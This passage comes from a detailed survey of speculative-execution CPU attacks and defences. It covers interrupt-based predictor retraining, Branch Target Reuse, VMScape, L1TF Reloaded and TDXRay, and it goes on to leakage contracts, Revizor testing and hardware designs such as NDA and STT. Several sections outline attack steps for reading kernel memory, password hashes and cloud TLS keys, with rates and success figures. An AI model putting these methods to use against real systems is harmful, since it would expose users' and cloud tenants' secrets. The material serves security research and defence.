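|---|---|---|
| Intel Cascade Lake Refresh | Overwriting the history on entry | 0.037% |
| Intel Arrow Lake | BHI_DIS_S | 0.22% |
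| AMD Zen 2 | Safe RET | 0.75% |
| AMD Zen 4 | Safe RET | 0% |

These rates are low, but an attacker can try many times. The attack failed on Zen 4 because Inception did not corrupt the top of its return stack. Later research on Inception suggests that an attacker might get around this with a suitable instruction in the handler. The Arrow Lake result was unexpected because earlier tests had shown that BHI_DIS_S stops the kernel from using history at all. Trujillo and Yan repeated the experiment on Raptor Lake, an older generation with the same setting, and saw no mispredictions. They suspect that Arrow Lake's BHI_DIS_S works like BHI_NO.

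The researchers built a complete attack only for Zen 2, where they could send the processor to any address. The attack ran on a current Linux kernel with the default defences and used all eight cores. It first found where Linux had placed the kernel in memory, which took about nine minutes and succeeded in all ten runs. It then read kernel memory at 5.47 bytes per second with 92 percent accuracy.

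At that rate, reading all of the machine's 16 gigabytes would take almost a century, so the attacker has to locate the useful data first. The file with the administrator's password hash begins with the word "root", so the researchers searched for it by testing a few bits at the start of each page. They found it in five of ten runs, in 18 minutes on average. Reading a line of 120 characters would then take about 22 seconds, or several times that to correct the errors. The search was easier than it would be on a busy server, because the researchers had filled more than 10 gigabytes of memory with their own data, which they could skip.

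The evidence is weaker for Intel chips. Trujillo and Yan put both the training branch and the victim branch into the kernel themselves, and lengthened the interval between cleaning and use. A real attacker would have to find suitable code in the kernel. InSpectre Gadget and Training Solo suggest that such code exists, but nobody has yet combined it with an interrupt to read secret data.

The obvious repair is to clean the predictor again when the interrupt ends. On AMD chips, the kernel can put safe addresses back on the return stack or return to the start of the Safe RET sequence. On Intel chips, cleaning the history again may make the mispredictions more reliable, because the attack works with any history that is the same before both branches. At present the history varies somewhat, because interrupts arrive at different points in the kernel's code. Overwriting it with the standard loop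 after every interrupt would make it identical each time. The newer history fence should work, judging by Intel's description, but older chips do not have it.

Postponing interrupts would also close the interval. For Safe RET, the kernel would have to turn interrupts off and on again at every return, which would slow it by an unknown amount. To protect Intel's defences, the kernel would have to block interrupts the whole time it runs, which would make the machine respond too slowly.

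The manufacturers disagreed about what to do. In *Safe RET Interrupt Vulnerability* (2026), AMD lists Zen 1 to Zen 4 as affected and attributes the problem to the way Linux implements Safe RET. It told the researchers it planned a kernel patch, and Linux has since merged one. Intel considers the attack a case of BHI and related problems that its guidance already covers, and its announcement *TONTOU* (2026) offers nothing further. Trujillo and Yan object that this guidance does not mention interrupts and that Linux's default settings do not stop the attack. Arm told them it does not actively protect against this kind of leak.

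### Branch Target Reuse: predictions for deleted code

A JIT compiler continually writes new machine code and deletes old code, often in the same memory. The processor makes sure that it officially runs the new code, but it does not necessarily erase predictions that lead to the old. VUSec, the security group at VU Amsterdam behind BHI and Training Solo, turned this into an attack described in *Branch Target Reuse* (2026):

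1. The attacker has the JIT compiler produce a first program and runs it, so that the predictor stores the address where it starts.
2. The attacker deletes the first program and loads a second one that occupies part of the same memory.
3. When the kernel or language runtime jumps to the second program, the processor predicts the old starting address. This now lies somewhere in the middle of the new code.

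Both programs belong to the same attacker and run in the same mode, so separating predictions by privilege level has no effect. The danger is that the processor can enter code at a point the compiler never intended. x86 instructions vary in length, so the same bytes can decode to different instructions if the processor starts at a different byte. An attacker can therefore choose harmless-looking constants that form a gadget when the processor treats them as instructions.

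VUSec demonstrated this on recent Intel chips with the classic BPF filters that Training Solo had used, and read kernel memory at 8 bytes per second despite all enabled defences. To work at that speed, the attack follows the kernel's own pointers through the list of running programs until it finds `su`, which lets a user log in as administrator, and then searches that program's memory for the password hash. Linux has an option that disguises constants in filters so that attackers can't hide instructions in them, but it is off by default, and VUSec bypassed it by hiding the instructions in jump distances.

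The results for language runtimes are less complete. In Firefox, WebAssembly code can place constants chosen by the attacker directly among the compiled instructions. On Intel chips, the old predictions remained after code was deleted and replaced. VUSec estimates that an attack could leak tens of bytes per second, but it has not built one that steals data from another page. It considers other tabs a plausible target because Firefox has not fully deployed site isolation, although Mozilla turned it on for desktop users in 2021.

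GraalVM, Oracle's runtime for several programming languages, has a sandbox hardened against Spectre. Its compiler masks the address of every memory access so that it stays inside the sandbox. VUSec produced code in which the stale prediction pointed just past the mask, directly at the read. V8's engineers had identified this weakness of masks years earlier. The attack failed in VUSec's tests because GraalVM's compilation and memory management overwrote the prediction before the attack could use it. This protection is accidental, and the researchers expect that better timing might get around it.

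The chip makers replied that IBPB already exists and that software should issue it. This is fairly practical for Linux. Filters are loaded and removed much less often than they run, so the kernel can issue the barrier when it reuses their memory instead of at every call. The kernel now does so on all cores and tries to avoid such reuse. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-64507* (2026), the kernel skips the barrier where a retpoline already protects the jump into the filter. At the end of July, Gupta's *Backports available* (2026) announced versions of the fix for older kernels. Oracle has also deployed defences. Issuing the barrier is harder for a browser, because its JIT compiler replaces code frequently and only the operating system can issue the barrier.

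### Repairs to one structure at a time

Each defence that Linux has used on AMD chips since 2018 depended on parts of the processor that it did not change.

| Defence | What it assumed | What disproved it |
|---|---|---|
| A speculation barrier before each indirect branch | The processor cannot run far enough ahead to leak data | Later tests |
| Retpoline | Returns take their predictions from the return stack alone | Retbleed |
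| jmp2ret | Only real calls change the return stack | Inception |
| Safe RET | Nothing retrains the predictor between the call and the return | Interrupt injection |

Each assumption was reasonable given what outsiders knew at the time. But researchers had to find out by experiment that AutoIBRS does more than its name suggests, and that one setting can behave differently on two generations of Intel chips, so a kernel developer cannot tell from the manual whether a fix covers every structure that can supply a prediction.

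Turning prediction off has worked better than clearing the predictor. Wiebing and Giuffrida left Zen 4 and Zen 5 out of most of their analysis because AutoIBRS stops these processors from predicting the kernel's indirect jumps and calls, so self-training can't exploit them. Intel offers a comparable setting, which is off by default. Zen 4 still predicts returns, so they remain exposed and Linux still needs Safe RET.

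Another broad repair is to issue IBPB at every kernel entry, which avoids the need to identify the vulnerable structure but slows the machine considerably. It has also failed at least once. Wikner and Razavi read privileged memory on some AMD systems configured this way, because IBPB did not erase everything the kernel's developers expected it to.

Removing features that help attackers also has limits. After BHI, Linux could close eBPF to ordinary users with little disruption. But Training Solo and Branch Target Reuse both relied on classic BPF filters, which Chrome and Docker use to confine untrusted code, so blocking those filters would weaken their sandboxes.

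## 2018 to 2026: leaks across the virtual machine boundary

Companies that run strangers' code often put it in virtual machines, because two guests share neither a process nor a kernel. Horn's attack of January 2018 had already crossed this boundary from a guest under KVM, the hypervisor built into the Linux kernel. The host kernel normally maps all physical memory, so an attacker who can read everything the host kernel can read can also read every other guest's memory.

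Retpolines, and later the separation of predictions in hardware, closed the route Horn had used. Researchers kept finding gaps in these defenses in laboratory tests, but nobody had reported a realistic attack on a commercial cloud, and many engineers doubted that one would work on a busy machine running unknown software. Two attacks published in August and September 2025 weakened these doubts. L1TF Reloaded stole a key from another virtual machine on Google's cloud, and VMScape read the memory of the program that runs a guest virtual machine.

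### Four domains and a missing barrier

eIBRS distinguishes four domains on a host with one guest: the host kernel, ordinary programs on the host, the guest kernel, and ordinary programs in the guest. KVM is part of the host kernel. QEMU, which emulates disks, network cards and other devices for the guest, is an ordinary program on the host. All four domains may use the same branch predictor.

Neither guest domain should be able to influence predictions in either host domain. Ordinary programs should not influence their own kernel, and separate guests should not influence each other. Before September 2025, a Linux host used different defences for different pairs:

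| Where the attacker trains the predictor | Where the victim runs | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Guest or host program | Host kernel | Hardware separation or retpolines |
| Guest program | Guest kernel | The same, if the guest kernel uses them |
| One guest | Another guest | IBPB when the core switches guests |
| One host program | Another host program | IBPB, usually only if a program requests it |
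| Guest | The guest's own QEMU process | None on AMD's Zen chips |

In an online comment, jcjgraf, one of the researchers who discovered VMScape, explained the last row. Zen chips protect the two kernels by effectively turning off speculation in them, but they cannot distinguish a host's user programs from a guest's. Software has to issue an IBPB between them. Linux did so when it switched processes, but a KVM guest runs inside the same process as its QEMU. When the guest needed an emulated device, the kernel handed control to QEMU without switching processes, so Linux issued no IBPB and the guest's training stayed in the predictor.

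### VMScape

Jean-Claude Graf and colleagues at ETH Zurich exploited this gap. Their program in the guest trains the predictor so that QEMU speculatively jumps to a gadget in QEMU's own code. According to SC Media, the attacker also gives the gadget more time to run by clearing the cache of data that QEMU needs, and finds QEMU's randomised position in memory by trial and error.

The paper's abstract, which Semiconductor Engineering reproduces, reports weaknesses in AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 5 and Intel's Coffee Lake chips. On a Zen 4 host, the attack read an unmodified QEMU process at 32 bytes per second. The researchers located and extracted a disk-encryption key within 1,092 seconds, or about 18 minutes, according to the paper as quoted in SecurityWeek's *VMScape*. Other press accounts give shorter times, including 128 seconds in SC Media. That is exactly how long it takes to read 4 kilobytes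 at 32 bytes per second, so the figure probably leaves out the time spent locating the key. SC Media also puts the attack's accuracy at 98.7 percent and its success rate at 43 percent.

VMScape exposes what the QEMU process can read, which may include keys that the cloud company keeps from the guest. It does not read one customer's virtual machine from another's. A QEMU process without such keys is still useful to an attacker, because an ordinary program in a guest may be able to attack the guest's kernel through QEMU, as the Linux kernel documentation's *VMSCAPE* warns. This matters to customers who run untrusted programs as separate processes inside one virtual machine.

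The Linux documentation also lists more affected Intel chips than the abstract does. Alder Lake and newer chips are affected because a guest's branch history can influence QEMU even where eIBRS separates the stored destinations. Some Cascade Lake chips are affected because their separation of guest and host has the flaw Training Solo revealed.

Xen, another widely used hypervisor, was not vulnerable to VMScape, mainly because it runs its device emulator, the equivalent of QEMU, in a separate privileged virtual machine and already issued an IBPB whenever it switched between virtual machines. Olivier Lambert, who wrote a blog post on the subject, argued in a comment quoted by Solar Designer (2025), in *CVE-2025-40300 / VMScape*, that Xen passes requests to the emulator through queues, so the emulator is less likely to run on the same core straight after the guest. According to jcjgraf, this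 makes the attack harder but does not prevent it.

Linux now issues an IBPB after a guest has run and before QEMU continues. If the kernel can handle the guest's request itself, it returns to the guest without issuing one. When simultaneous multithreading (SMT) is on, complete protection also requires a processor setting that stops one thread of a core from influencing the other's indirect branches. Chip makers did not treat VMScape as a hardware flaw, because IBPB was available and software had not used it when switching from the guest to QEMU.

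The slowdown depends heavily on how often QEMU runs, though the abstract describes it as minimal in common scenarios. Gupta (2025), in *VMSCAPE optimization for BHI variant*, measured network transfers between guest and host on an Intel Emerald Rapids server. A guest with one virtual processor lost up to 12.5 percent of its throughput when QEMU handled the packets, and up to 4.3 percent when the host kernel did most of that work. With four virtual processors the loss was at most 3.7 percent, and one test ran 3.5 percent faster, so differences of a few percent may be noise.

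Gupta proposed clearing only the branch history on Alder Lake and newer Intel chips, where the history is the only problem. This kept the performance loss below 4 percent in every network test. Disk access gained more. Jack Wang reported on the Linux kernel mailing list in September 2025 that a guest on an Intel Sierra Forest server performed 204,000 disk operations per second with IBPB and 323,000 with the lighter method. AMD's chips cannot use it because they do not separate the stored destinations themselves.

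### L1TF Reloaded: two harmless flaws combined

L1TF, the flaw behind Foreshadow, lets a guest read any physical address on the host if the data is in the core's first-level cache. A complete software fix would require turning off the second layer of page tables, which is too slow for a cloud. Operators instead try to keep secrets out of the cache while a guest is running. Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues, in *Rain*, set out what an attacking guest can still read under different combinations of defences:

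| | SMT without restrictions | Core scheduling | SMT off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cache flush | Host and other guests | Host and other guests | Host and other guests |
| Flush before every entry to a guest | Host and other guests | Host | Neither |

Amazon and Google used core scheduling with a cache flush that the host sometimes skips, which is the Linux default. This stops one guest from reading another directly, but for short periods the hypervisor still handles requests on one thread while the attacker's guest runs on the other. Linux developers had doubted that anyone could exploit this, because the hypervisor seldom handles anything secret during those periods.

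Hertogh and colleagues, mostly from VU Amsterdam, found a way to make the hypervisor load the secrets. They used a *half-Spectre gadget*, which has the bounds check and the first read of an ordinary variant 1 gadget but lacks the second read that would reveal the value. Programmers had left many of these in place because they leak nothing by themselves. The attack combines one with L1TF:

1. One of the guest's virtual processors repeatedly sends KVM a valid request, so that the branch predictor learns to expect a successful bounds check.
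2. It then sends a request with a number far outside the array. KVM speculatively reads memory at the corresponding address, and the core loads the data into its first-level cache.
3. The guest's second virtual processor runs on the same core's other thread. It uses L1TF to read the data from the cache.

Core scheduling even helps the attacker, because it places the attacker's two virtual processors on one core. KVM's array lies in the region where the host kernel maps all physical memory, so the out-of-range index can reach any guest's data.

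The researchers found their gadget within a few hours of reading KVM's code. Google's engineers had tried to remove all such gadgets from KVM in 2020 but missed this one. A bounds check followed by an array access is one of the most common patterns in software, and automatic scanners are not guaranteed to find every dangerous case.

### Why Google leaked a key and Amazon did not

The attack reads only about one byte per second, which is too slow to search the hundreds of gigabytes of memory in a cloud server. Hertogh and colleagues therefore followed the kernel's records. They started from the host's record of their own virtual machine, went through the host's list of running programs to the victim's virtual machine, and found its page tables. They used these to find the victim's list of programs, then its Nginx web server, and then the server's private key. Anyone with this key can impersonate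 the website. At each stage, the researchers compared what they had read with what they expected and went back if the two did not match.

| | Google Cloud, N1 machines | Amazon EC2, C5 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes read correctly at about one byte per second | About 50 percent | About 95 percent |
| Host data | Leaked | Leaked |
| Other guests' data | Leaked, including the private key | Not leaked |

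Google had an undisclosed defence that made half of the leaked bytes wrong, but the researchers overcame it with repeated reads and checks. Amazon's machines leaked more accurately, and the researchers could see that two other virtual machines were running. But the host kernel had no mapping for those machines' memory, so KVM could not load it even speculatively, and the attack could not leak it. VUSec, the researchers' laboratory, concluded in its disclosure report that Google's customer data had been at direct risk, and that Amazon's security was weakened without direct risk to customers' data.

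On Google's cloud, 25 of 28 attempts recovered the whole key, in 14.2 hours on average. More than three quarters of that time went into finding the physical address of KVM's array, which took from half an hour to three days. Reading the key took about 24 minutes. The researchers then added virtual machines that constantly used the cache, disk and network, and made 100 requests per second to the victim's web server. All ten attempts under this load succeeded, in 15.2 hours on average. Over several months, neither company's monitoring detected the attacks, although Google had watched for some kinds of L1TF attack since 2018.

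For safety, the researchers rented whole machines and attacked only their own virtual machines. Amazon and Google confirmed that their shared machines use the same hardware and software as the rented ones. A real attacker would still have to get a virtual machine onto the victim's server, which the experiment skipped. The attack also needs an old processor. Four of Amazon's 10 general-purpose machine types with Intel chips, and four of Google's 20 Intel-based types, may use affected processors, but neither company publishes how many of these processors it still runs.

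Google paid the researchers more than $150,000, the largest reward its cloud programme had given. A Linux patch masked the array index in the gadget, and Amazon and Google both deployed it. Google also adopted a broader defence like the one that had protected Amazon's customers.

### Hiding guests from the hypervisor

Cloud companies can apply the idea behind kernel page-table isolation to the hypervisor by removing guests' memory from its page tables. A gadget in the hypervisor then has no address for another customer's data, whichever predictor the attacker manipulates. The defence can therefore also work against undiscovered attacks.

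Microsoft adopted a version of this, called *HyperClear*, for its Hyper-V hypervisor in 2018. It combines core scheduling with a separate hypervisor address space for each virtual processor, and keeps sensitive data out of the memory these address spaces share.

Nitro, Amazon's hypervisor, is based on KVM but leaves guest memory out of the host kernel's map. Hertogh and colleagues confirmed this with their attack and found that Nitro also does not keep guests' registers in KVM's usual records. Amazon did not disclose exactly what it removes. The researchers did not check whether guest data remained elsewhere, such as in the host's buffers for disk and network transfers, which are hard to unmap because many parts of the system need them.

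Google's new defence, *address space isolation* (ASI), gives KVM two address spaces. KVM normally runs in a restricted one without sensitive data. When it needs memory outside that space, the processor switches to the full address space, and the kernel can then apply slow measures such as flushing. Most requests never need the full address space, so the kernel rarely has to use these measures. Google turned ASI on for its processors vulnerable to L1TF.

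In all these designs, developers must decide which data is sensitive, and a mistake leaves that data exposed. Treating everything as secret unless they have identified it as harmless reduces this risk but requires more changes to the hypervisor. Either way, the hypervisor's own code and data must stay mapped. Hertogh and colleagues argue that an attacker can use even seemingly harmless host data to find the kernel's randomised position or to aim a different attack that corrupts memory.

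### Separate cores and dedicated hosts

Even if each customer has whole cores, the hypervisor still runs on them, which is why L1TF Reloaded worked. Strict core scheduling deals with this by stopping a core's second thread whenever the first enters the hypervisor, but it slows the machine considerably, and neither Amazon nor Google used it. Quarantine, a research design, runs the host kernel on separate cores and sends guests' requests there. This would have stopped L1TF Reloaded and other attacks that read data within a core. Its designers have not reported its performance with more than one virtual machine.

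Customers can also rent a *dedicated host*, a physical machine that runs only their virtual machines. Other customers' virtual machines run on different hardware, so attacks from them can't reach the dedicated host. Dedicated hosts run the same hypervisor as shared ones, however, so they add no protection between the customer's own virtual machines. A company that runs its users' programs on a dedicated host has the same problem as the cloud provider, and must either use a separate machine for each user it wants to isolate fully or rely on the hypervisor's defences.

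### Confidential computing: protection from the host

Intel's TDX and Arm's CCA, like AMD's SEV, protect a guest from the company that hosts it. The hypervisor still schedules the guest and decides when to interrupt it, which gives a malicious host much better conditions for a side-channel attack than a neighbouring customer has.

Encryption does not hide which memory a program uses, and manufacturers limit their security promises accordingly. AMD said in its 2020 white paper on SEV-SNP that the technology does not protect against traditional cache attacks such as Prime+Probe. AMD promised protection against Transient Scheduler Attacks, but SKYFALL bypassed that protection.

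Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *TDXRay*, showed that a host can recover a user's prompt to a language model running in a TDX guest without decrypting the guest's memory. TDX encrypts each guest's memory with a separate key, but the processor's caches cannot hold two copies of a line that differ only in their key. When the host accesses the same physical address with another key, the two copies conflict, and the host can tell from the timing whether the guest has used that line. Before a language model processes a prompt, a program splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, by looking them up in a table. These lookups depend on the text, just as table lookups in older AES software depend on the secret key, and a single recording of them was enough to recover the prompt. The researchers suggest labelling cache lines with the key's number so that both copies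 can coexist. Until processors do this, software can disguise its memory accesses by moving data around and making extra accesses.

TDX has withstood some attempted attacks. The *TDX module* is Intel-supplied software that runs between the hypervisor and the protected guests. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) reports several Spectre gadgets in this module. The reviewers tried to exploit one that speculatively loads a value from outside an array and returns it to the guest, which would then use it to choose a cache line. The attack failed, and Intel confirmed that speculation does not continue past the instruction that enters a guest.

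Arm's stated aims for CCA are broader. *CCX* (Schulze, Holz and Freiling, 2026) reports that CCA's threat model considers timing attacks and Rowhammer. This does not guarantee that every chip prevents them, and Schulze and colleagues had to use an emulator and a development board because no CCA hardware was publicly available.

These technologies protect the guest from the host, so they help less than their name suggests when an operator wants to confine untrusted code in the guest. A confidential virtual machine still shares caches and predictors with its neighbours, and the hypervisor still needs protection from the code inside.

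## 2018 to 2026: processors redesigned and tested to leak less

Software defences depend on processor details that manufacturers rarely publish and can change in the next chip. Some researchers therefore want manufacturers to guarantee more in the processor manual. In 2018, Ge and colleagues called for a new contract between hardware and software after documented resets failed to clear the caches and predictors they tested. Reineke (2026), in *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts*, adds that a designer can introduce an optimisation that makes safe programs leak without breaking any guarantee in the manual.

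Hardware alone cannot prevent every leak. In one of Reineke's examples, a program waits either 1 second or 100 seconds depending on a secret, so it leaks on any processor. Another program multiplies by a secret, and leaks only on chips where some multiplications finish sooner than others. Programmers would need a processor manual that lists which leaks they must prevent and which ones the chip prevents. Walter and colleagues want a single specification that covers both correct results and the information a program can get from the cache. They call the optimisations behind Meltdown and Spectre "inherently buggy", whereas Kocher and colleagues had blamed the specification.

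### Hiding speculative reads from the cache

*InvisiSpec*, a design from 2018, keeps speculative reads from changing the caches by putting the data in a small separate buffer. Once the read is safe, the processor repeats it and updates the caches. Another core may have changed the data in the meantime, so the processor sometimes has to check that the first value was still correct. If the processor guessed wrong, it discards the read and leaves the caches unchanged.

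One version protects reads that follow an unresolved branch. A stricter version protects every read that the processor might still discard, for example because of an exception or an interrupt. In *Correction*, a revision of their paper, Yan, Choi and colleagues report simulated slowdowns of 5 percent for the first version and 17 percent for the stricter one, compared with 21 and 72 percent in the original. In the revised simulations, speculation barriers giving the same two levels of protection slowed the programs by 82 and 231 percent.

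Yan and colleagues did not try to hide other effects of speculation, such as competition for arithmetic units. *Speculative Interference Attacks* (Behnia, Sahu and colleagues, 2021) showed that these effects can still change the cache. A transient instruction can delay earlier instructions that are running at the same time and whose results the processor will keep. If a program reads two addresses, X and Y, whose data compete for the same places in the cache, transient instructions can make the processor read X before Y or Y before X, depending on a secret bit. The cache keeps track of which line the program used last, so the order reveals the bit. InvisiSpec does not hide these reads because they are part of correct execution.

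The team, which included Intel engineers, built three such attacks on a real machine. In all three, the attacker could measure the cache from another core, so turning off simultaneous multithreading (SMT) would not be enough to prevent them.

### Withholding data until it is safe

In *NDA*, Weisse, Neal and colleagues (2019) argued that there would always be another channel to close. They showed that transient instructions could also leave a secret in the branch target buffer, which InvisiSpec does not protect. But every attack they knew of needed one transient instruction to obtain the secret and another to reveal it. NDA lets the processor read speculatively but withholds the result from later instructions until the read is safe. In the bounds-check example, the processor still fetches the secret byte but does not pass it to the multiplication.

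This works whatever channel the attacker uses, but it also delays many harmless instructions. In simulations, a version of NDA aimed at Spectre-type attacks slowed programs by 10.7 percent. The strictest version, which also stops Meltdown-type attacks, slowed them by 125 percent.

*Speculative Taint Tracking* (STT) delays only the instructions that could reveal the result of a speculative read. The processor marks, or *taints*, that result and everything it calculates from it. Simple arithmetic on tainted values can continue because it takes the same time whatever the values are. In the bounds-check example, the processor can multiply the secret byte by 256, but it cannot use the product as an address until it has resolved the bounds check. In *Speculative Taint Tracking (STT)*, Yu, Yan and colleagues (2021) reported simulated slowdowns of 8.5 or 14.5 percent, depending on which kinds of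 speculation the design covers. They also proved, for a model of a processor with STT, that data read only by transient instructions does not affect how the processor uses its hardware.

STT's designers had to identify every instruction that could reveal a value, but they wrongly assumed that transient writes were safe if the processor did not let them affect other caches. The processor may translate a write's address early and keep the translation in a small cache called the *TLB*. Loughlin, Neal and colleagues used this in *DOLMA* (2021) to recover a secret byte from a simulated processor with STT switched on. In their simulations, STT also slowed programs by 8.7 to 44.5 percent, more than its designers had reported.

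These slowdowns all came from simulators, which can leave out circuit details. *ShadowBinding* (Kvalsvik, 2025) added both defences to a detailed hardware design for an open RISC-V core. On the core's fastest configuration, performance fell by about 22 percent with NDA and by 27 to 35 percent with two versions of STT. The slower version of STT has to work out the taints of several instructions in one clock cycle. Each taint may depend on the one before, so the clock has to run more slowly. NDA completed fewer instructions per cycle than STT but was faster overall because its circuits are simpler. The losses were larger on faster cores, and if that trend continues, they would be well over 30 percent on leading commercial processors.

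### Contracts for what a chip may leak

Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues (2020), in *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation*, developed a way to state exactly what such designs promise. For a program *p* and a starting state *s*, a contract defines a list *C*(*p*, *s*) of what the run may reveal, such as the addresses it reads. Let *H*(*p*, *s*) be everything an attacker can observe in the hardware during the run. A chip satisfies the contract if, for every program and every pair of starting states *s* and *s*′,

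if *C*(*p*, *s*) = *C*(*p*, *s*′), then *H*(*p*, *s*) = *H*(*p*, *s*′).

In other words, two starting states that look the same under the contract must also look the same to the attacker.

The earlier bounds-check code can serve as a test. Its first array has 16 entries, and the attacker asks for position 4,000, where a secret byte is stored. Consider two starting states that differ only in that byte:

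| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Secret byte | 65 | 66 |
| Array positions read in correct execution | None | None |
| Position of `array2` read speculatively | 16,640 | 16,896 |

A strict contract might reveal only the program's path and the addresses it reads in correct execution. Both states look the same under this contract, because the bounds check fails and the program reads neither array. But an ordinary speculating processor loads a different cache line in each case, so it violates the contract.

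A weaker contract also allows the processor to leak the addresses it reads after a wrong guess. The two states now differ under the contract, so the chip is allowed to let the attacker distinguish them. The programmer must then prevent the leak, for example by adding a speculation barrier.

Guarnieri and colleagues found that NDA and STT fit a third contract, which allows the processor to leak any value that the program reads in correct execution, but no value that is read only speculatively. The chip must therefore hide the secret byte in this example. Ordinary bounds checks are enough for a sandbox, and the compiler does not have to add barriers. The contract does not help encryption software, which has to read its key in correct execution. Guarnieri and colleagues proved these results for a simple model in which the processor guesses only about branches.

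### Testing chips against a contract

Outsiders cannot check a commercial chip's design because manufacturers keep it secret, but they can test the chip. *Revizor*, an open-source tool, searches for contract violations in four steps:

1. It generates a short random program and a set of random inputs.
2. An emulator runs the program on each input and records what the contract allows it to reveal.
3. The real chip runs the program on the same inputs, and Revizor measures which cache lines change.
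4. Revizor looks for two inputs with the same record in the emulator but different measurements on the chip. Such a pair indicates a leak that the contract does not allow.

The original Revizor tested code only in kernel mode. Oleksenko and colleagues extended it in 2025 to programs that cross an isolation boundary, such as a guest that hands control to the host and then to another guest. Their contract lets the attacker learn which addresses the victim accesses and where it jumps, because operating systems do not normally hide these, but nothing else about the victim's data.

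Switching between virtual machines also runs undisclosed microcode, which makes the measurements vary even when the input stays the same. The researchers therefore compared groups of measurements statistically. They started with 15 measurements per input and took up to 320 when they suspected a leak.

Researchers ran almost 30 million programs on three Intel and three AMD chips over 88 machine-days. They detected all six known kinds of leak that could appear in their setup and four new ones, including the two original Transient Scheduler Attacks. Only two alarms were false. Two of the new leaks contradicted AMD's claim in a white paper that its chips did not let programs speculatively read privileged registers.

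The tool can also test patches. Intel's command for emptying the first-level cache stopped both Foreshadow and the buffer attacks of May 2019, but an older instruction that empties every level stopped neither. An early Linux patch for a leak from AMD's division circuits also failed the tool's test. Linux developers nearly adopted that patch before outside reviewers found the problem.

When a tool finds no leaks, that result applies only to the cases it tested. By default, the 2025 tests left out indirect jumps, so they were not designed to find attacks such as Branch History Injection. Random tests can also miss a leak that needs an unusual sequence of instructions.

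In *AMuLeT*, Fu, Klein and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to simulated processors, so that designers can test a defence before building it. They made the simulated caches smaller so that programs would compete for space more often and reveal leaks sooner. Within three hours, they found nine flaws, six of them previously unknown, in four published defences. In InvisiSpec, they found a new bug and an interference attack that needs only one thread. An undocumented optimisation in the published code of SpecLFB, a defence from 2024, left the first speculative read unprotected.

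### Time protection and divided predictors

With *time protection*, the operating system prevents programs from affecting each other's timing, whether or not the processor speculates. Ge, Heiser and other researchers built it into seL4, a small kernel whose developers used a computer to prove it correct.

The kernel divides resources between programs where it can and clears the others every time it switches programs. A memory page's physical address determines which part of a large shared cache can hold its data, so the kernel can give each program pages that use a different part. It also gives each program its own copy of most of the kernel, because shared kernel code would leave traces in the cache. It clears the core's smaller caches and predictors on every switch.

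The clearing itself can leak information, because it takes longer if the previous program has changed more data. The kernel therefore waits until a fixed time has passed before it starts the next program. If clearing takes between 10 and 30 microseconds, for example, the next program always starts after 30. This works only if the chip can clear everything that the kernel cannot divide, and the chips that Ge and colleagues tested could not. It also does not stop programs on different cores from slowing each other down by competing for access to memory.

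*Half&Half* (2023) divides the direction predictor, which software cannot clear directly on existing Intel chips. Its designers found that one bit of a branch's address determines which half of the predictor's tables the processor uses. A compiler can therefore place the branches of two programs so that each uses a different half. This requires no new hardware, but one bit can separate only two parties, and the method does not protect the predicted destinations of indirect branches.

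### What recent proofs assume

*Triosecuris* (Baumann, Kim and colleagues, 2026), previously called SpecIBT, stops variant 2 from bypassing masks and similar compiler defences. It uses CET, an Intel feature that requires indirect calls to land on marked instructions. Before each indirect call, the program saves the intended destination in a register. Each function starts by comparing this value with its own address. If they differ, the processor has mispredicted the destination, and the program masks every value that could leak. A similar check covers returns.

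Baumann and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof that a protected program leaks no more with speculation than the original program leaks without it. The proof covers wrong guesses about branches, indirect calls and returns. It assumes an idealised version of CET that also works during speculation. Intel has confirmed that some of its current processors enforce CET during speculation and that it intends to keep doing so. The proof also assumes that the processor predicts returns only to places just after a call, which requires a special setting. The proof is for a simplified programming language. Baumann and colleagues have not built the defence into a real compiler, so its effect on speed is unknown.

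Other tools check individual programs. *Detecting speculative leaks with compositional semantics* (Fabian, Guarnieri and colleagues, 2026) describes Spectector, a tool for proving that a program's speculative execution reveals nothing beyond what its correct execution already does. Spectector can consider several kinds of wrong guess by the processor together. For example, a program may replace a pointer to a secret with a pointer to public data, then use the pointer in a branch that should not run. The secret leaks only if the processor both mispredicts the branch and reads the old pointer, so an analysis that considers each kind of guess separately would miss the leak.

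Spectector analyzes the worst case for the guesses it models, so its proofs do not depend on how a particular predictor works. But it models only five kinds of speculation, and it assumes an attacker who sees only memory addresses and the program's path. Covering the value predictors that FLOP exploited on Apple's chips would require a new model.

Walter and colleagues apply proof techniques to the processor. They add to its specification an imaginary instruction that reports whether an address is in the cache. The specification permits either answer for memory that the program may use, which leaves designers free to manage the cache as they like, but the answer must be no for all other memory. A chip that leaks secrets through the cache by transient execution fails to meet this specification. The researchers checked these definitions by automated testing on very small processor models and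 considered only leaks through the cache.

*dfence* (2026) combines hardware and software. It proposes barriers that stop chosen values from leaking without halting all speculation. Its proof covers variant 1 and two forms of variant 4, but not variant 2.

### What manufacturers have adopted

Manufacturers have made narrower changes. Reineke points out that the timing promises from Arm, Intel and RISC-V do not rule out timing differences caused by speculation, and considers it an open question how to express these promises as leakage contracts. AMD's AutoIBRS restricts speculation but is not a general promise about what a program may leak. RISC-V's extension against transient leaks is still a proposal.

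Designs such as NDA and STT would give sandboxes a much broader guarantee. Kvalsvik said in 2025 that industry was considering them, but the measured slowdowns are a strong argument against adopting them in their current form. A manufacturer that promised to satisfy a contract would also have to check that its chips did so. Researchers have proved that a few simple open-source cores satisfy contracts, but Reineke doubts that current methods could handle commercial processors, even with full access to their designs.

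## Leak rates, recorded use and the cost of defence since 2018

Manufacturers have been slow to adopt broad hardware defences because they reduce performance. Engineers have argued since 2018 about whether the attacks can do enough harm to justify that loss. Sceptics point out that most of the attacks leak data very slowly and that nobody has identified a victim.

### How long it takes to steal a secret

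At VMScape's rate of 32 bytes per second, a gigabyte (2³⁰ bytes) takes about 388 days to read. A 32-byte encryption key takes one second if the attacker knows where it is. The total time is roughly

preparation + (bytes read while searching + bytes in the secret) ÷ leak rate.

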